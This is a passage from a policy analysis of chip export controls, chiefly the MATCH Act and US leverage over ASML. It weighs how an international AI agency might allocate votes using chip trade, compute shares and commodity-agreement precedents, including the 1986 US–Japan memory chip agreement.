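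Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and the Senate on 2 April 2026. As introduced, the bill gave allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, after which the Commerce Department would impose the restrictions itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The committee's version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), set a deadline of 240 days, allowed one extension of up to 60 more, and would expire after five years.

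In July, senators planned to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to a package of changes to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Support grew in November, after reports linked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

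The Dutch government had already opposed the bill's reach across borders in letters to parliament, as ChinaTalk notes. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated the objection, calling extraterritorial measures, which apply one country's rules outside its borders, "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) described a further warning as one of the strongest the government had yet given Washington on the subject, and reported that parliament supported ASML.

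In early December the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to let it into the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Faisal expected the full text within days, and reports that the deadline for allies is again 150 days and that negotiators have softened the rule on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work.

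Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. President Trump would find this one hard to veto because he wants its military spending, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

### American authority over Dutch machines

The foreign direct product rule is the legal basis for the threat to ASML. Export controls normally apply to goods that leave the country imposing them. Under this rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they never enter the United States. On this basis, the US government says ASML needs an American licence to sell a Dutch machine to a Chinese factory.

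The committee's bill would extend this claim about as far as possible. It covers any foreign machine with any controlled American content. It also covers machines containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American software, technology or equipment. Since American companies have 96 per cent of the market for chip-design software, hardly any modern machine would be exempt.

The bill also sets out what would happen if an ally missed the deadline. The Commerce Department would write to the heads of the equipment companies, describing the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. If the ally's government later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own. If Washington then concluded that the government had weakened those controls, even just by approving too many individual licences, it would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. American officials would therefore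 be checking how the Netherlands decided on licences, although the Dutch government would still issue them.

A company that defied the rule could face fines, asset seizures and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk. Losing American technology matters most because ASML needs American parts, just as TSMC needs ASML's machines. So at least two governments, besides those of the countries where the factories are, can stop leading-edge production, and a count of chips made would not reflect the power of either. Any votes the United States earned from its own chip plants would be unrelated to its power over ASML.

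This power has political limits. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume work, and the administration dropped the order a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the Dutch would resist as hard, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security while the MATCH Act mostly threatens the revenue of particular companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly let Washington use the rule to stop smugglers in other countries.

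### The sponsors, the Dutch and ASML

The bill's sponsors argue that machines matter more than chips, because a smuggled chip wears out or becomes obsolete in a few years, while a lithography machine can go on printing new ones. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips", said Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters also call it unfair that American toolmakers have given up business in China that their Dutch and Japanese rivals have kept. They see a coordination problem too, because a restriction works only if every supplier adopts it, and CNAS argues that no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market. The bill's deadline, backed by a penalty, is meant to get these countries to move together.

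The Dutch government has itself restricted exports to China, so its main objection is over who decides. According to IO+, it wants each country to set its own controls and prefers to judge licences case by case. Critics in Europe add that Washington is asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while Nvidia still sells some AI chips in China. This complaint is fair. CNAS concedes it and says the United States should tighten its own chip sales if it wants allies to cooperate.

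The Dutch also have money at stake. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's 32.7 billion euros in revenue in 2025, though the company expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full ban on servicing would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent.

Dassen also warned in October that limits on sales would only lead Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but even CNAS accepts that American controls have intensified China's efforts. The warning is less convincing for lithography than for etching and deposition, the steps that carve patterns into the wafer and add new layers. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese companies are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips in those two steps. In lithography they are well behind, and losing ASML's machines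 might set back China's advanced chipmaking for years. CNAS argues that continued sales also help China catch up, because Chinese engineers learn from servicing imported machines.

If Dassen is right, using the chokepoint makes it end sooner. The committee's bill allows for this by defining chokepoint equipment as tools that China and the other targeted countries cannot yet make in large numbers and to a comparable standard, and by having American officials review the list every year. Equipment therefore qualifies because those countries lack a substitute, regardless of market share, and that can change suddenly.

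### Whether votes would bind either government

Suppose an AI agency with votes allocated by chip output already existed, and its council decided that ASML should keep servicing machines in China. The United States could still threaten ASML under US law, and the company would have to weigh the council's resolution against losing its American parts. If the council instead voted to end servicing, the Dutch government could keep issuing licences. With only five votes, it would have almost no say over the decision and so little reason to respect it.

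For an agency that wants to restrain AI, a government that keeps supplying machines against the council's wishes is the more serious problem, because it could defeat the limit altogether. A government that refuses to supply them makes the limit tighter than the council intended, which at first hurts only the members who expected access. But those members would then have good reason to build their own machines, and the agency would lose a convenient point of control.

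If an exporter refused to sell, the council of the 1949 wheat agreement could order it to. A chip treaty could similarly oblige the Netherlands to license machines and servicing for members that kept within the agreed limits. That obligation would be harder to enforce, because ASML's customers have no other supplier, whereas a wheat importer could buy elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price, if its supplier broke its promise.

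A defender of the commodity model can reply that votes never forced large exporters to join or stay either. Nobody could have made Brazil stay in the coffee agreement, and Argentina and Russia never joined the wheat agreement. Countries that had already decided membership was worthwhile used votes to settle disputes, and the Netherlands and the United States could do the same.

The reply is correct, but a coffee exporter gained much less power from being able to leave. Brazil's departure would have left the other exporters with well over half the trade. If ASML stopped supplying and servicing its machines, every leading-edge factory would eventually have trouble operating. Brazil also could not forbid Colombia to sell coffee, whereas the United States claims a similar right over ASML's sales.

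A distributed majority, which requires a majority within each group of members, fits chokepoints better than vote shares do, because vetoes don't have to add up to a fixed total. The coffee agreement let exporters and importers each block a decision this way. A chip treaty could add a third group, for countries that control essential equipment, and require a majority there too. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan would then have influence that didn't depend on how many chips they made.

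This would make decisions harder to reach, and other countries could ask for the same treatment, as Austria might for its wafer-bonding tools. The treaty would also need a way to remove the equipment group's veto if a rival to ASML appeared. If amendments needed a majority in every group, the countries in the equipment group would have to agree to give up their veto.

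## The trade in chips: countries that are both producers and consumers

Even with a separate group for equipment makers, a chip council would have to sort its other members into exporters and importers. This was easy for coffee, which grows in the tropics and sells mostly elsewhere. Chips cross several borders during production, so a country that exports a lot of chips usually imports a lot too.

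### Large exporters that are also large importers

Customs offices record chips, formally called integrated circuits, under heading 8542 of a tariff code that nearly all countries share. The table shows nine economies' trade under that heading in 2024, in billions of dollars. The figures come from Trade Map, a database run by the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the United Nations and the WTO. The EU row is the sum for the 27 member states, including trade among them.

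| Economy | Exports | Imports | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 220.1 | 226.9 | −6.8 |
| Taiwan | 164.9 | 94.3 | +70.6 |
| China | 160.0 | 386.7 | −226.7 |
| South Korea | 120.2 | 60.5 | +59.7 |
| Singapore | 119.2 | 97.9 | +21.3 |
| Malaysia | 76.7 | 54.3 | +22.5 |
| United States | 50.7 | 40.4 | +10.3 |
| European Union | 48.3 | 59.4 | −11.1 |
| Japan | 32.5 | 23.3 | +9.2 |

All nine import at least half as much as they export. The available 2025 figures are larger but show the same pattern. Caixin Global's *Chips Drive China's Electronics Exports* (2026) puts China's exports at a record 201.9 billion dollars. The yuan totals in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* put imports at 2.1 times exports, which implies about 424 billion dollars. Malaysia's chip imports rose by a quarter to 67.6 billion dollars, according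 to World's Top Exports' *Malaysia's Top 10 Imports*. Bank of Scotland's *Foreign Trade in Figures* puts chips at 32.6 per cent of Hong Kong's imports, and Trading Economics' *Hong Kong Imports By Category* puts the total at 835 billion dollars, so Hong Kong imported about 272 billion dollars' worth of chips.

Assembly explains much of this. China imported 630 billion dollars of electronic components in 2023, more than the United States, the EU and Singapore combined, according to the Global Electronics Association, an industry body. Many of those parts leave the country inside finished goods. In 2025 China exported 751 million smartphones, as well as computers and related equipment worth 203.1 billion dollars. Its chip deficit is therefore a poor measure of how many chips people in China use.

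Hong Kong differs because it mostly passes chips on. In the first five months of 2026 it re-exported 124 billion dollars' worth to mainland China, or 52 per cent of the mainland's chip imports, according to The Next Web's *Hong Kong now handles more than half of China's chip imports* (2026). Companies use the city for its frequent air freight, free port and easier payments. About 40 per cent of the chips it handles come from the mainland. A chip that leaves Shenzhen for Hong Kong and then returns can appear in the statistics four times, as an export and an import for both the mainland and Hong Kong.

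Statisticians can treat this trade in different ways, and the resulting figures differ widely. OEC, a website that reprocesses customs data, puts Hong Kong's chip exports in 2022 at only 10.6 billion dollars, against imports of 201 billion. Singapore is a net exporter in the table above but a net importer in OEC's 2023 data, with 64.2 billion dollars of exports and 85.6 billion of imports. The table covers a different year, but re-exports are probably the larger reason for the discrepancy. ACCIÓ's *Singapur*, a profile by Catalonia's trade agency, describes Singapore as a re-export base.

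### One accelerator's route to a data centre

Nvidia designs its AI accelerators, chips built to train and run AI models, largely in California and sends the designs to TSMC as computer files. American customs records no chip export because no chip has crossed a border, even though the design accounts for much of the final price.

TSMC prints the processor for an accelerator on wafers in Taiwan. A company such as SK Hynix makes stacks of fast memory in South Korea and flies them to Taiwan, where a packaging plant joins them to the processor. The finished accelerator goes to a server factory, perhaps in Mexico, and the server goes to a data centre in Texas.

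Suppose the memory is worth 2,000 dollars and the finished accelerator 20,000. Under heading 8542, South Korea then exports 2,000 dollars' worth of chips to Taiwan, and Taiwan exports 20,000 dollars' worth to Mexico. The server enters the United States under the heading for computers. The United States, which designed the accelerator and will use it, has therefore neither exported nor imported a chip, so it earns no votes.

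This is why the United States looks like a small buyer in the table. A chart from Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, combines Taiwan's exports of chips with those of data-processing units, a category that covers much AI hardware. The American share of this combined total rose from 4 per cent to 29.7 per cent in 2025, while the combined share of China and Hong Kong fell from an average of 57 per cent in 2017–2022 to 30.9 per cent. These figures record where the goods were first shipped, and some will have been re-exported.

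Taiwan's chip imports were worth 48 per cent of its chip exports in 2022 and 64 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. The share probably rose in part because Taiwan imports Korean memory for AI accelerators. Taiwan's surplus in chips fell from 96 billion dollars in 2022 to 71 billion in 2024, even as AI companies came to depend more on Taiwan. If votes had followed net trade, Taiwan's claim to them would have shrunk by a quarter in those two years.

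### Where a chip comes from

A treaty could try to exclude re-exports by counting only chips that originate in the exporting country, but governments do not agree on where a chip originates. The 1962 coffee agreement had certificates of origin, and nobody could dispute where a coffee bush grew.

In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, the China Semiconductor Industry Association, citing Chinese customs rules, advised importers to declare a chip's origin as the place where its wafer was fabricated, whether or not the chip was already packaged. An Nvidia processor fabricated by TSMC in Taiwan therefore counted as Taiwanese and escaped China's tariffs on American goods. A chip fabricated by Texas Instruments in Texas counted as American, even if it was packaged in Malaysia.

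American customs officials apply a general test called substantial transformation. A product comes from the last country where work on it created a new article with a different name, character or use. Officials decide case by case, but their rulings have usually treated packaging as enough. This is the stage at which a plant cuts up the wafer, wires each chip to its contacts and seals it in a case. The same chip can thus have two origins:

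| Wafer made in | Packaged in | Origin under the Chinese guidance | Usual origin under the US test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| United States | Malaysia | United States | Malaysia |
| United States | Taiwan | United States | Taiwan |
| United States | China | United States | China |

The Chinese rule would move votes towards countries with fabrication plants, and the American test would move them towards countries that package chips. Malaysia's chip industry mostly does packaging and testing, so the country would lose most of its exporting votes under the Chinese rule but keep them under the American test. The last row is awkward for both governments, because each one's rule would give the vote to the other country. Both governments wrote their rules for collecting tariffs, and in a negotiation over votes each would have a reason to argue for the other's rule.

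Neither rule gives the country that designed the chip any votes for it. The fabrication rule is also harder to apply to an accelerator, which contains silicon from plants in at least two countries. Negotiators could settle this by counting only where the main processor was made. But a rule of origin decides which country gets the votes, whereas the wheat treaty's conversion of flour into grain only adjusted the totals.

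### Three ways of counting votes

There are two ways to calculate votes from the trade table. The gross count distributes 1,000 exporting votes in proportion to each economy's total exports and 1,000 importing votes in proportion to its total imports, so every economy belongs to both groups. The net count puts each economy in one group, depending on whether it has a surplus or a deficit, and distributes that group's votes in proportion to the size of each member's balance.

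Neither count shows where chips are finally used, and customs data can't supply that information. For an AI agency, the best substitute is a count of the computing power that AI developers have installed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, gathered data on 500 large systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. A third count can use these shares to divide the importing group's 1,000 votes, treating users of computing power as the consumers.

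The table leaves out basic votes and caps, and rounds the results so that each group has exactly 1,000 votes.

| Economy | Gross: exporting votes | Gross: importing votes | Net: group and votes | Votes by AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 161 | 371 | importing, 927 | 150 |
| Hong Kong | 222 | 217 | importing, 28 | part of 100 |
| Taiwan | 166 | 90 | exporting, 365 | part of 100 |
| Singapore | 120 | 94 | exporting, 110 | part of 100 |
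| South Korea | 121 | 58 | exporting, 309 | part of 100 |
| Malaysia | 77 | 52 | exporting, 116 | part of 100 |
| European Union | 49 | 57 | importing, 45 | part of 100 |
| United States | 51 | 39 | exporting, 53 | 750 |
| Japan | 33 | 22 | exporting, 47 | part of 100 |

Hong Kong benefits most from the gross count, with 439 votes across the two groups, more than Taiwan and South Korea combined. Hong Kong has its own seat in the WTO, so Beijing could reasonably ask for one here. China and Hong Kong would then hold 588 importing votes, enough to carry or block any ordinary decision among importers. With 383 exporting votes, they could also block any decision that needed two-thirds of the exporting votes. The United States would have 90 votes in all, fewer than Malaysia.

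Under the net count, Hong Kong has almost no votes, and Taiwan and South Korea together hold two-thirds of the exporting votes. China has as many as 927 importing votes partly because the table covers only nine economies. Vietnam, India and Mexico all had larger deficits than the EU in 2024, and if they joined, China would have about 706. The coffee agreement weighted importers by what they bought, without subtracting what they sold. If a chip treaty used trade balances to classify members as exporters or importers but weighted their votes by gross trade, Hong Kong would have 337 importing votes and China would have 575.

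The United States changes position the most, from a minor exporter by net trade to the dominant consumer by compute, with 750 votes. Capping it at 400 would give China 360 votes and all other countries together 240. China would gain, as it did when the cap took votes from Taiwan.

Epoch AI's figures are less reliable than customs data. The study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Chinese owners disclose little about their systems, and companies have added a great deal of capacity since March 2025. The American lead is so large that the United States probably still ranks first despite these gaps, but China's share could easily change by several percentage points.

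Compute is a better guide than chip production to who shapes AI. Taiwan dominates the production of advanced chips, but its data centres are in the last tenth of Epoch AI's count, which also includes those of Japan, the EU and everyone else. Malaysia exported more chips than the United States in 2024, but no Malaysian company trains a leading AI model. Whoever controls a large stock of accelerators decides which models to train on them and who may use the results. The government of the country where the accelerators are located can inspect them or cut off their power. A chip-producing country can restrict only the supply of new chips, which gives it a great deal of power over a few years but little over the accelerators already running.

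If votes were allocated by compute, a treaty would have to assign American-owned data centres abroad to either the owner's country or the host. Malaysia's imports of computers rose by 78.8 per cent in 2025, to 18.3 billion dollars, according to World's Top Exports, and some of these machines were probably servers for foreign cloud companies. Counting by location would give Malaysia the votes for those servers, while counting by ownership would give most of them to the United States. Either way, a government could gain votes by encouraging more data centres, even though the agency may want to limit them.

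### Classing members by net trade

Commodity agreements already cover countries that both export and import the commodity. Germany, for example, roasts and re-exports much of the coffee it buys. The 2007 coffee agreement defines an exporting member as one whose exports exceed its imports, whereas the grains convention leaves the classification to its council.

Classifying countries by net trade would work well enough for several chip traders. Taiwan and South Korea are clearly net exporters and China is clearly a net importer, whichever recent year the council used. Other countries' imports and exports are too close to equal. Hong Kong's deficit in 2024 was 1.5 per cent of its total chip trade. Austria exported 918 million dollars of chips and had a surplus of less than 2 million, so if it had joined on its own, one large order could have moved it to the importing group.

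Small errors in export figures matter more when a treaty subtracts imports from exports. World's Top Exports' *Malaysia's Top 10 Exports* puts chips at 27.3 per cent of the country's 375.8 billion dollars of exports in 2025, while ACCIÓ's *Malàisia* puts them at 31.5 per cent. The difference, about 16 billion dollars, would raise Malaysia's chip exports by 15 per cent but its surplus by almost half, from 35 billion to 51 billion.

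Averaging trade over several years, as the cocoa rules do, would stop members from switching between the exporter and importer groups every year, but it would still misclassify the United States. Its small surplus would put it among the exporters, where Taiwan and South Korea could outvote it, even though the agency's decisions would affect its companies mainly as users of chips.

### The single list for sugar

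The International Sugar Organization's *International Sugar Agreement* (1992) distributes 2,000 votes among all members, without separating exporters from importers, and adjusts each member's votes every year according to both its exports and its imports. Exports and imports on the free market each have a weight of 35 per cent, and exports and imports under special arrangements each have a weight of 15 per cent. In each category, the secretariat averages the member's highest three of the last four years. Every member has at least six votes.

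The majority rules limit what large traders can do. The council first seeks consensus. If there is none, an ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes and the support of at least half of the members voting. Important decisions need two-thirds of both.

If exports and imports of chips counted equally, the sugar method would give China 537 of the 2,000 votes, Hong Kong 439, Taiwan 255 and the United States 89. Countries such as Singapore would no longer have to be classified as either exporters or importers. But re-exported chips would count in full twice, as imports and again as exports. China and Hong Kong would together have almost 49 per cent of the votes. Because of the headcount rule, they could not pass a decision without other members, but they could easily block an important one. They could also keep the treaty from taking full effect, which under the sugar agreement required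 ratification by governments with 60 per cent of the votes.

A defender of the comparison could adapt the sugar formula by giving re-exported chips little or no weight, in which case Hong Kong would lose most of its votes. Sugar council members have already agreed to discount one kind of trade, since sugar traded under special arrangements earns less than half as much weight as free-market sugar. If a chip treaty also charged members a fixed amount per vote, as the sugar council does, they would have little reason to exaggerate their trade.

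These are advantages for a body that collects statistics and gives governments a place to consult, which is mostly what the sugar organisation does. But the sugar agreement of 1977, which restricted exports, kept separate groups with 1,000 votes each. Once a council can impose limits, members with opposite interests want protection from each other, and on a single list their only protection is their numbers. The discount would also do nothing for the United States, whose imported accelerators would still arrive as computers.

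### Chambers for the seabed

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, divides its council into more than two groups. Under a 1994 agreement, four of the 36 seats go to large consumers of the minerals found there, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, four to major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land, six to developing states with special interests, and eighteen to states chosen for a fair spread of regions. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing states among the other members form a fourth.

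Each state has one vote. Forethought summarises the rule for important decisions as two-thirds of the council plus a majority in every chamber. The agreement's wording on the chambers is slightly looser, requiring only that no chamber's majority oppose the decision. Sharing out the proceeds of mining requires consensus.

The agreement also limits a state that qualifies for more than one chamber to representing only one of them. A chip agency could have chambers for countries that host large amounts of compute, countries whose companies invest in it, chip producers and developing states. China could qualify for all four and would have to choose one. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia would no longer force a choice between owner and host, because Malaysia could sit with the hosts and the United States with the investors.

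This arrangement also depends less on exact statistics. The council needs to know which states are among the largest in each role, but not their shares to the nearest tenth of a per cent. A 16-billion-dollar error in the figure for Malaysia's exports might change which state took the last producer seat, but it would have no other effect.

The drawback is that a country's size no longer affects its vote within a chamber. If China allowed Taiwan a seat, Taiwan's vote would count the same as the fourth-largest producer's, and three small producers could block a decision that Taiwan supported. The United States could likewise be outvoted among the investors, which Washington may find hard to accept. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority because developing countries refused weighted votes. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 1994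 agreement reserved a consumer's seat for the United States and the Senate has still never approved the treaty.

Weighting the votes within each chamber, by compute for hosts and by fabrication for producers, would answer the objection. Countries would again dispute the data, but only within each chamber, and Hong Kong's re-exports would earn it no votes in any chamber. Decisions would still be slow. By the end of 2025, after more than a decade of work, the Authority had not agreed rules for commercial mining, although environmental objections account for much of that delay. An agency that had to respond to new AI systems within months could use the chambers to set its general limits, but would need a faster procedure for applying them.

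## The 1986 US–Japan chip agreement: an attempt to manage prices

Governments have tried to manage the price of chips as well as coffee and tin. In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and aimed to increase foreign companies' share of Japan's chip market. Of all chip pacts, this one came closest to a commodity agreement, but it had no council or votes, and most of the countries that bought the chips had no part in it.

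### Why memory chips resemble a commodity

The agreement mainly concerned DRAM, the memory that holds the data a computer is using. DRAM chips follow common standards, so a computer maker can replace one company's chips with another's. *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) says this brings the market close to perfect competition, with sellers competing largely on price. Processors vary much more, and a customer who has designed a product around one can't easily switch.

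Memory chips are also prone to gluts and shortages. A factory costs a lot to build, but each extra chip costs little to make. When demand is weak, companies keep producing and undercut each other, because any price above the cost of materials and labour is better than no sale. When demand recovers, supply is slow to catch up because new factories take years to open. Coffee has a similar cycle, since a new tree takes several years to bear fruit.

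The American industry's chip sales fell by 17.5 per cent in the slump of 1984–86. By the end of 1985, every American company that sold DRAM on the open market except Micron and Texas Instruments had stopped making it. American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. Irwin doubts that the Japanese companies were losing money on these sales. But in March 1986 the Commerce Department announced provisional duties averaging almost 40 per cent on newer Japanese DRAM chips, and Japan agreed to a deal before the duties became permanent.

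### Price floors, monitoring and a market share

Each Japanese company reported its sales and production costs to the Commerce Department, which calculated a minimum American price for that company every quarter. Companies with lower costs got lower minimums, so they could still undercut their rivals. The minimums applied to DRAM and to EPROM, which keeps its data without power.

If the minimums had applied only in the United States, American computer makers would have competed with foreign rivals who paid less for memory. Japan therefore agreed to monitor its companies' costs and prices in other markets too. It did so in 16 markets, from Brazil to Taiwan, according to GATT's *Japan* (1988), a panel report on the agreement. GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the WTO.

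In a secret letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. Their share was 8.5 per cent in the spring of 1986. The wording left it unclear whether this was a promise, and the two governments later disagreed about it. In the main agreement, whose text is in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), both governments also agreed to avoid policies that would cause "inordinate increases" in chipmaking capacity.

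Although the agreement was about prices, Japan could raise them only by reducing supply. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) published demand forecasts and asked companies to match production to them. It asked for 23 per cent less output in the first quarter of 1987 than in the last quarter of 1986, and 32 per cent less in the second. It also checked costs and prices before granting export licences, which delayed some shipments by up to three months. The effect was much like a coffee quota's, except that a single ministry set the limits and buyers had no vote.

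### Tariffs, higher prices and who gained

At first many companies ignored MITI, and chips remained much cheaper in Asia than in the United States. Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew chips to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the border by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than 40,000 dollars.

On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $135 million of this to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in Japan's own market. Japanese companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely. The United States lifted the dumping part by November but kept the rest until 1991. Here the United States judged Japan and chose the penalty itself, whereas under the coffee agreement the council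 decided whether to punish a member.

The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when it would normally have fallen. Irwin attributes this mainly to a boom in computer sales, along with MITI's production cuts. EPROM prices did not jump in the same way, even though the minimums applied to them too. American companies still made EPROMs, so Japan had a smaller share of that market and less power to raise the price. The minimums alone evidently could not cause a large increase.

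Irwin cites a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, who put the cost to buyers at 1.2 billion dollars. Foreign chipmakers gained 835 million dollars and American chipmakers only 260 million. Hufbauer and Elliott also attributed about 2,300 American chip jobs to the agreement, so each job cost buyers around 520,000 dollars. Micron and Texas Instruments did well, and higher prices helped Samsung and other South Korean companies enter the market faster.

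Japanese companies had about 90 per cent of the memory business (Baldwin, 1994, *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*), so most of the extra profit went to the companies the United States had accused of dumping. The minimum prices didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also got cheaper memory than their foreign competitors.

American computer makers, led by IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem, organised against the agreement in 1989. When the two governments renewed it in 1991, they dropped the minimum prices but kept the 20 per cent target, which foreign companies reached at the end of 1992.

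### The European complaint

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, challenged the agreement at GATT in October 1986. It argued that high Japanese export prices helped American chip exporters and raised costs for European users, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*. The Community also argued that only an importing country could decide whether cheap imports did it more harm than good.

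Other buyers had similar complaints. Singapore told the panel that the price of DRAM had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 or more, and that companies that used to wait four to six weeks for chips were waiting up to three months. Small local companies without supply contracts suffered most. Brazil reported increases of 10 to 25 per cent. The panel was cautious about these figures because many other things affect chip prices, but it found some evidence that Japanese export prices had risen.

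Japan replied that MITI's requests were not legally binding and that companies had cut exports in their own interest. The panel found that companies had strong enough reasons to comply and that the restrictions depended essentially on government action, so in March 1988 it ruled that Japan had broken GATT's ban on export restrictions. It rejected a separate claim that Japan's efforts to open its own market favoured American products.

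According to SUNS (1988), a trade news service, Japan's ambassador promised to comply if GATT's members adopted the report. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that by March 1989 Japan had decided to collect export prices only after the chips had left the country. The ruling thus loosened the controls but gave importing countries no say in any future agreement.

The Havana Charter gave exporters and importers equal votes to prevent this kind of bargain. The United States and Japan were the two largest chip exporters, so together they would have dominated the exporting group. Under a distributed majority, the importing group could still have rejected the production cuts.

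Importers' votes would not have protected every buyer, though. In 1986 the United States exported more chips than it imported, so a council that classed members by net trade would have put it among the exporters. American computer makers would have had to rely on their own government, which took its negotiating positions from the chipmakers, whose representatives often sat in the next room during the talks. European governments also had chipmakers to protect, and in 1989 the European Community made its own agreement with Japan, which set minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

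A full commodity agreement might also have had a legal advantage. GATT allows exceptions for commodity agreements that meet certain conditions, and the principles behind those conditions include an equal voice for importers. Chips probably would not qualify, however, because the drafters had farm products and minerals in mind.

### A floor without a ceiling

Exporters and importers can both gain from a steady price. Suppose a memory chip would sell for 2 dollars in a glut and 6 dollars in a shortage, and a treaty keeps the price between 3 and 5 dollars. Exporters gain a dollar on each chip in a glut and give up a dollar in a shortage, while importers do the reverse. If gluts and shortages are equally common, neither side profits from the treaty on average, but both can plan their investments with less risk.

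Each side also has to trust the other to keep its promise. Exporters will be tempted to sell above the ceiling in a shortage, and importers to buy below the floor in a glut. Both therefore have reason to want a say in how the council sets the range and deals with cheating. The 1949 wheat agreement was a bargain of this kind.

The 1986 agreement set minimum prices but no maximum. When American computer makers ran short of memory in 1988, it did not require Japanese companies to sell to them at a fixed price. Importing countries would have had little reason to accept such terms, even with half the votes.

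Some memory makers now offer customers private contracts that set a price range. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that these ranges kept some sellers' prices for server memory from rising as fast as the market in the last quarter of 2026. So a price range can work for memory, at least between companies that have agreed to it.

### Falling costs and buffer stocks

Chip prices are harder to manage than the price of wheat or tin because companies rapidly get better at making each generation of chip as they produce more of it, and their costs fall steeply. Suppose a chip costs 5 dollars to make in its first year and 2 dollars in its second, when the company makes twice as many. The average cost is 3 dollars, and the company may charge that from the start to win customers. A minimum price based on current costs would prohibit the 3-dollar price in the first year.

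Such a minimum also goes out of date within months. The first American minimums relied on old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256-kilobit DRAM had almost doubled. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, argues that the learning effect made the price floor especially harmful, because the floor forced companies to cut capacity and raised prices worldwide.

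A buffer stock like the one for tin has a different problem. It works only if the goods keep their value until the manager sells them. In the example below, the manager buys at 20 per cent below the normal price and sells three years later at 20 per cent above it. The normal price of tin stays the same, while that of a given amount of memory falls by 30 per cent a year. The example excludes storage and interest.

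| | Tin | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal price at the time of purchase | $100 | $100 |
| Price paid in the glut | $80 | $80 |
| Normal price three years later | $100 | $34 |
| Sale price in the shortage | $120 | $41 |
| Gain or loss | +$40 | −$39 |

To break even on the memory, the manager would need a shortage that pushed the price to 2.3 times its normal level. The chips might also be hard to sell, because makers introduced a new generation of DRAM about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s. Irwin notes that a company unprepared for the change could lose its sales within months. Even the manager of the tin buffer stock ran out of money in October 1985, after years of holding up the price.

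Stored chips don't always lose value. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the industry had 31 weeks of memory inventory in early 2023, before the market went into a severe shortage. Han (2026) reported in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* that even older types of memory were becoming more expensive by July 2026. A manager who had bought in 2023 would have made a large profit, but only because the shortage was so extreme.

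A stock of AI accelerators would likewise lose value as newer chips appeared. It would also be odd for an AI agency to own, because selling from it to lower the price would add to the compute the agency was trying to limit.

### The shortage of 2026

AI accelerators use a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Profit margins on HBM are 70 per cent or more, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for ordinary DRAM, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China Hawks for Higher Prices of Digital Devices* (2026). Memory makers responded by moving production to HBM, which used 2 per cent of their wafers in 2023 and was expected to use 20 per cent by the end of 2026. That left less capacity for the memory in phones and laptops.

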